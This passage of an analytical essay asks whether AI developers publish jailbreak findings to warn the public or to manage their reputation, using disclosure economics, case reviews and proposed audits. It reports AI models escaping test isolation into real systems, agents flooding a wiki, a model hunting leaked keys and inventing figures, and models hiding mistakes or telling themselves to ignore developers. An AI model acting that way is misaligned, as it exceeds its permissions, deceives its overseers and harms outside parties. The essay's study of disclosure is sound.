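A self-interested report can still be useful. Researchers who worked on defences against many-shot jailbreaking needed Anthropic's measurements to be right, whatever its reasons for publishing them. Disclosures can also lead other companies to check their own records. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a competitor's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its test records. It found that three Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed. The competitor had disclosed an incident, not a jailbreak, but jailbreak reports can prompt the same kind of search.

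The security profession's experience supports the same conclusion. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that giving researchers access and a clear process for reporting flaws tends to produce more robust products. Many AI developers' terms of service discourage the necessary testing, and some developers have told researchers to redact their findings. These arguments support more disclosure, including by people the company would rather keep quiet, but they don't excuse a company that publishes selectively.

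Attacking selective disclosure can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell note that activists denounced BP, which advertised its work on global warming, more than Exxon, long one of the loudest sceptics about climate change. OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably complain of similar treatment, since a developer that publishes nothing gives critics much less to criticise.

Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests which companies would respond by going quiet. Suppose critics can punish selective disclosure so severely that it never pays. A company with one good result and one bad result then has to publish both or neither. It publishes both if

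r < 1 / (2 − θ)

where r is the chance that any given result is good and θ is the chance that the company knows the result when it reports. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67. A company with an r of 0.5 publishes both results, because people expected little of it and the good one helps. A company with an r of 0.8 publishes neither, because people already think well of it and the bad result would do more damage than the good one could repair. So the threat of punishment silences companies with good records, as long as outsiders can believe that they don't know their own results.

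When θ rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and the better company also publishes both results. People can be fairly sure that the company knows about any failures, so they take silence as a sign that it is hiding one. A rule requiring every developer to test its models for jailbreaks, or an evaluator like METR working inside the company, could have a similar effect. Critics who demand testing first are less likely to end up with fewer reports.

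Legal risk could also affect what companies publish. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, making the still untested allegation that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. A company could reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less about safety. But Brinsa argues that an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence. A published jailbreak might then help to show that a company knew about a weakness while advertising its safeguards. Its lawyers could ask for more modest advertising or fewer jailbreak reports, but only more modest advertising would leave the public better informed.

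## What evidence would separate warning from reputation management

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what companies reveal by publishing or withholding information, mostly about products and earnings forecasts. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, because an AI developer also knows things about its models that customers can't check.

### What silence gives away

Suppose everyone knows that a company has tested its model. The result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and higher scores make the company look better. If the company keeps quiet, readers might first guess that its result is average, 0.5. Any company with a better result would then publish it. Only results below 0.5 would stay unpublished, so readers should lower their guess about silent companies to 0.25. Companies with results above 0.25 would then publish too, and the guess would drop to 0.125.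 This continues until only a company with the worst possible result has no reason to publish.

Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that the argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and readers know that the company has a result.

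Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing later earnings, because investors often can't be sure the company has such information. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with nothing to report.

An example shows how much can stay hidden. Suppose a company has a result half the time, and it withholds any result that scores below a cutoff, t. When readers hear nothing, there are two possibilities:

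- The company has no result. This happens half the time, and readers expect such a company to score 1/2.
- The company has a result below t and is hiding it. This happens t/2 of the time, because the company has a result half the time and a fraction t of results fall below t. The hidden results average t/2.

Readers value silence at the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens:

V = (1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t)

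A company whose result is exactly t should do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so t = V. Multiplying out gives 2t + 2t² = 1 + t², or t² + 2t − 1 = 0. The positive solution is t = √2 − 1, about 0.41.

In this example, the company withholds the worst 41% of its results. The results it publishes average 0.71, while all its results average 0.5. It publishes nothing 71% of the time, and about 29% of those silences hide a bad result. Readers know the cutoff and correctly mark silence down, but they still can't tell which silent companies are hiding a result and which have none.

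The cutoff depends on the probability q that the company has nothing to report. The same steps give a cutoff of √q ÷ (1 + √q), so the company can hide only the worst 24% of its results when q is 0.1 and the worst 9% when q is 0.01. Anything that convinces readers that a company has findings therefore makes it harder for the company to hide the bad ones.

Readers already know that every leading model can be jailbroken, as Davies reported, so a developer hides nothing by leaving that out. It can still hide details, such as how much an attacker would have to spend or how long a known flaw went unrepaired. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that unravelling also fails when a company cannot prove it has no evidence, so a developer with nothing to hide can't easily clear itself either.

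*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a company may still disclose everything when readers are unsure what it knows, provided that they assume the worst about silence. The same model also allows partial disclosure. If the result carries over to AI, a developer has less to gain from silence when its customers treat it as bad news.

### Honest reasons for withholding

A company may also withhold results because publishing has drawbacks. Suppose everyone knows that it has a result, but legal risk, staff time and worry about helping attackers reduce the benefit of publishing by 0.2. At the cutoff t, the score minus 0.2 must equal the average of the withheld results, so t − 0.2 = t/2, and t is 0.4. That is almost the same cutoff as in Dye's example, so an outsider who saw only what the two companies published could hardly tell the one that feared helping attackers from the one that was taking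 advantage of its readers' ignorance.

These models also assume that whatever a company publishes is true. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give an audit as one reason this might hold. But a true figure about jailbreaks can still mislead, because the result depends heavily on the test. Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and again with longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Longer conversations worked less well on some other models. Turning on reasoning cut the rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in long conversations by almost 45 percentage points. A company could run all of these tests and truthfully publish only the most flattering result.

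### How far one report should change a reader's mind

A company is sincere, as the term is used here, if it would have published a jailbreak even with no gain to its image. A report is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to publish it. That difference usually comes from a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would lose too much by copying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good publicity from a report is worth 3 units to any company, and that a sincere company also values warning people at 4. If publishing does 2 units of harm, both a sincere company and one that only wants publicity will publish, so readers learn nothing about motive. If it does 5 units, only the sincere company publishes, and if it does 8, neither does. Publication distinguishes the two kinds of company only when the harm is between 3 and 7 units.

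Readers can measure how strongly a report supports a company's sincerity with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the report if the company is sincere divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is not. Suppose a sincere company would publish a report that describes a patched flaw and links to a product with probability 0.6, and an insincere company would do so with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.75, and a reader who initially gave sincerity a probability of 0.5 would lower it to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43.

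Suppose the report describes a severe, unpatched flaw found only in the company's own model. If a sincere company would publish it with probability 0.2 and an insincere one with probability 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 10, and belief in the company's sincerity rises from 0.5 to 0.2 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.91.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the figures are only illustrative. Changing them shifts the result without reversing it. If insincere companies publish severe flaws twice as often as assumed, the probability that the company is sincere still reaches 0.83. The initial estimate of sincerity matters more. A reader who started at 0.1 would end up at about 0.53.

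Reports from the same company also can't be assumed to be independent evidence. Ten posts about patched flaws may all result from one decision by a communications department, in which case they provide little more evidence than one post.

Publishing the method behind a severe, unpatched jailbreak could get people hurt, so a company that cared about warning the public would often withhold it. That is why the probability for a sincere company is only 0.2. But the company could still announce that its current model has a serious unfixed jailbreak, say how broad it is and when it expects a repair, and leave out the method. Readers would think less of its product, and attackers would learn little that they didn't already assume.

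### Seven things to look for

Outsiders can look for seven kinds of evidence.

1. What publishing cost the company, which depends mainly on whose models have the flaw. The cost has gone up since the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government then decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well.
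2. How many findings the company made and how many it published. A company that publishes a fair sample will include some that embarrass it.
3. When it published. A delay that ends when a fix is ready suits a security motive, while a delay that ends on the day of a product launch suits a commercial one. The two often coincide, because a new model may contain the fix.
4. How it treated flaws that outsiders found. The company didn't choose to look for these, so its response shows what it does with news it didn't plan for.
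5. Whether readers could protect themselves without paying.
6. What it did afterwards. A company that only wanted credit has little reason to report later that its fix had failed.
7. What managers wrote to one another before they approved the report.

Free fixes are fairly weak evidence, because a company that sells filters can give away a useful fix and still gain customers. Internal documents are the strongest evidence and the hardest to get. The table applies the tests to the cases from earlier sections.

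| Case | Cost to the company | Timing | Flaws outsiders found | Free fix | Follow-up | Findings withheld and internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Low to moderate: shared flaw, but shown mainly on Claude | After a private briefing; date of discovery unknown | Does not apply | Yes, in the paper | Two co-authors published a better fix in 2025 | Unknown |
| Crescendo, 2024 | Low: shared flaw | Three months after notice to developers, soon after a filter launch | Does not apply | Yes | Microsoft added the attack to its free testing tool | Unknown |
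| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Low: mostly rivals' models | After updates to Copilot; length of notice unknown | Does not apply | Only in general terms | Microsoft added the attack to its free testing tool | Unknown |
| Constitutional Classifiers challenge, 2025 | High: only Anthropic's defence failed | Three days after the challenge closed | Paid for and announced | The design, but no ready-made filter | Anthropic reported four more jailbreaks in 2026 | Unknown |
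| OpenAI and Anthropic joint evaluation, 2025 | Moderate: a rival published criticism | After OpenAI had launched GPT-5 | Each company let the other write its own report | Does not apply | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Very high, but not by choice | After the government had acted | Disputed at first, then a more open reporting programme | A severity scale | New classifier within three weeks | Unknown |

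The cost of a disclosure is evidence of sincerity only when the company accepts it voluntarily. Fable 5 cost Anthropic more than all the other cases together cost anyone, but it is the least informative case about sincerity. Amazon reported the jailbreak and the government imposed the controls, so Anthropic never had to choose between telling the public and protecting its sales.

Anthropic's classifier challenge suggests warning more than reputation management. Anthropic promised in advance to announce any successful jailbreak, so it accepted the risk of having to report a failure before it knew the result. Its 2026 report of four more jailbreaks is weaker evidence of warning because it came with an upgrade.

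It doesn't count against a company that publishing a jailbreak did it little harm. Disclosing Crescendo couldn't have hurt Microsoft much, because its rivals' models had the same flaw, so a reader has to look at other kinds of evidence.

The last column matters most to the charge of safety-washing, and it is the same in every row because nobody outside these companies knows what they found and kept private. But several outside sources provide indirect evidence.

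### Independent measurement

Until recently, developers mostly described their safeguards by comparing each new model with their previous one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its July comparison of four developers, criticises this practice because it shows whether a model has improved but not whether it is secure. FAR.AI had found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one for either of the latter two would cost an attacker more than $14,000, compared with about $24 for a Grok jailbreak that covered only hacking. Some of the ingredients came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes.

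A comparison like this helps in judging motive because safety-washing requires a product to seem safer than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a lot about how their models fail, and their models proved harder to break than Grok. If they had been as easy to break, critics would have had strong evidence that the candour was covering for weak defences. The result doesn't clear the companies, because a company that knows its safeguards are better than its rivals' risks less by talking about jailbreaks. The same result would therefore appear if both published mainly to advertise. Four models are also too few to show any pattern.

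FAR.AI tested the models, not the companies' accounts of them. Someone would still have to ask business customers which of the four models they thought was hardest to break, and by how much, then compare the answers with the measured costs. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI would be wrong to think their model nearly unbreakable, even though those companies' models did best, because FAR.AI didn't try every kind of attack.

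FAR.AI also published a minimal standard, a list of attacks that a leading model ought to withstand. It based the list entirely on defences that other developers already use. A company that advertises its safeguards but fails the standard can't say that the problem is unsolved, because its competitors have solved it.

### Grading what companies share

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than jailbreaks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5.

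| Company | Sharing information | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

Every company except Meta did better on sharing information than overall. A critic could take this as a sign that companies find it easier to talk about safety than to practise it. The panel made a similar criticism of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, finding that their leaders' reassuring messages didn't match how the companies behaved commercially or on legislation. It didn't name Anthropic in that criticism, but it listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to danger limits.

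The grades can't show much more than that. The panel graded plans for controlling much more powerful AI especially harshly, giving no company better than a D+, which lowered every overall grade. The information-sharing grade also measures how much a company publishes, so Anthropic could earn its B+ with either a fair or a flattering sample of its findings, and the experts couldn't tell which.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour

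Outsiders rarely learn of findings that a developer has kept to itself, but they did in September 2026. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over an abandoned wiki for German software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

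The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it had treated the incident as a case of misalignment like others it had already shared, and that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web thought this was partly fair. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious security breach and fifteen for serious harm, but machine-written posts on a dead wiki don't fall into either category. Reports under the code also go to regulators, not the public.

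This was misalignment rather than a jailbreak, since nobody had tricked the models, but it still fits Dye's account well. Few people could have known that OpenAI had such a finding, so staying silent did the company no harm until someone else published.

On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for such cases and disclosed six more. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then sort it. OpenAI promises to publish ready cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer. An employee who argues for publication and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

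The six cases were unflattering. One model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models aimed to hide their mistakes. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions resembling a jailbreak in its own notes, telling itself to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected notes. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily and hoped to inform shared standards.

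A company interested only in its image would probably not have volunteered these damaging details. But OpenAI promised the framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki, when the company already had an image to repair. OpenAI may well have been both sincere and trying to limit the damage.

OpenAI's reporting procedure sets fixed deadlines, which take away some of the company's control over timing, and it lets employees who disagree with a decision appeal. But OpenAI still decides which track a case belongs on, and it could put its most awkward cases on the slow one. The deadlines also don't cover the time before anyone notices the behaviour, which may be months. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six cases as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, but the earliest dates from October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI needed months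 to notice some of them.

OpenAI could extend the same procedure to jailbreaks. It already handles some outside findings in a similar way. In August 2026 it reported incidents in which its models had gone beyond the limits of a test, which two outside testing partners had discovered (OpenAI, 2026). But participants in its biology bounty still can't publish anything.

Praise from critics is a poor measure of how much such candour misleads readers. When OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and said so, Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the company had "done a good thing", but he also complained that it did not seem to grasp how serious the situation was.

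### What former employees say

People who have worked on safety reports know things that outside tests can't reveal. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he wanted the companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. He also called his former colleagues smart and hard-working.

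Robinson was well placed to say whether OpenAI had left awkward findings out of its reports. In the passages that Reuters and Constantin quoted, he discusses speed and care but doesn't accuse the company of such omissions, which is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour. He had quit and was criticising the company in a national magazine, so he had less reason than most to protect it, but he may have held back things he was obliged to keep confidential. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

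Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune. If Kokotajlo was right, people responsible for OpenAI's reputation helped choose what it published in 2024. But he was describing research on AI risk in general, and he gave no example of a jailbreak report that they stopped.

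Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and was the first author of the Constitutional Classifiers paper, left in February 2026. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say why he was leaving, so the remark could refer to publishing decisions or to almost anything else, and a critic who quotes it as evidence about jailbreak reports is guessing.

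Insider testimony has a bias that is hard to correct. People who are content with how their employer publishes tend to stay and say little, and those who leave may be bound by agreements or hold shares in the company. Useful testimony would come from someone who handled a particular paper and can say what happened to it. Carlini came close to this when he wrote that he had to force his recent papers through at Google DeepMind, but he kept the details private.

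### Studies that could settle it

The simplest study would use a register in which developers log every jailbreak when a tester confirms it, before anyone discusses publication. Each entry would give the date, the model, the severity and whether a fix existed. An outside body would hold the log so that nobody could edit it later, and the contents could stay secret for as long as necessary. Even the running total would be useful, because readers would know from it that the company had findings. In Dye's model, readers judge a company's silence more harshly when they know it has something to disclose.

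After a year or two, a researcher could compare the jailbreaks a company published with those it logged. Suppose the company logged 40 that it has since fixed, 12 of them severe, and published 10 of the 40. A random sample of 10 would include about three severe ones on average and would have about a 1.5% chance of including none, so ten mild reports would be strong evidence of selective publication. The comparison should include only fixed jailbreaks, because a responsible company might reasonably hold back severe ones that still worked.

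A company could get around the register by not testing for problems it would rather not know about. The register should therefore list each round of testing when it begins, whatever the result. Outsiders who report jailbreaks through a bounty could check that their reports appear in it.

An event study would collect every jailbreak report a company had published and count how many appeared close to one of its product launches. A company with 12 launches a year is within three days of one on as many as 84 days, or 23% of the year. If the timing were random, about five of 20 reports would fall on those days, and the probability of ten or more would be under 1%. The six cases in the table are far too few for this test, and they come from three companies.

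If publication dates matched launches, the company could have been waiting for either publicity or a fix. The register's dates would help distinguish the two by showing how long each finding had been ready. If a company usually published flattering findings within a month and embarrassing ones after a year, even though both kinds had been fixed, security couldn't explain the difference.

The most direct method is an audit. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller that has a duty to disclose and must pay damages if an investigator catches it withholding. A simpler version can be applied to the example from the start of this section. If withholding carries an expected penalty of 0.1, for instance a one-in-five chance of a fine of 0.5, the cutoff drops from 0.41 to about 0.32. To make the company publish even its worst result, the expected penalty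 would have to be 0.5, which is what a company with a score of 0 could gain by staying silent if readers assumed that every silent company had no results. With only a one-in-five chance of detection, that would require a fine of 2.5, two and a half times the value of the best possible result.

Regulators and courts may get the documents before any auditor does. The Next Web also reported that California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and that 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. But lawsuits tend to bring out the most damaging messages, which are no more representative than the jailbreak papers a company chooses to publish.

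An auditor with full access should give more weight to which papers managers approved than to how they explained those decisions in writing. Managers who expect their memos to be read will write them carefully. A pattern of approvals is harder to disguise, for example if they approved nine out of ten papers about flaws that rivals shared but three out of ten about flaws that only their own model had.
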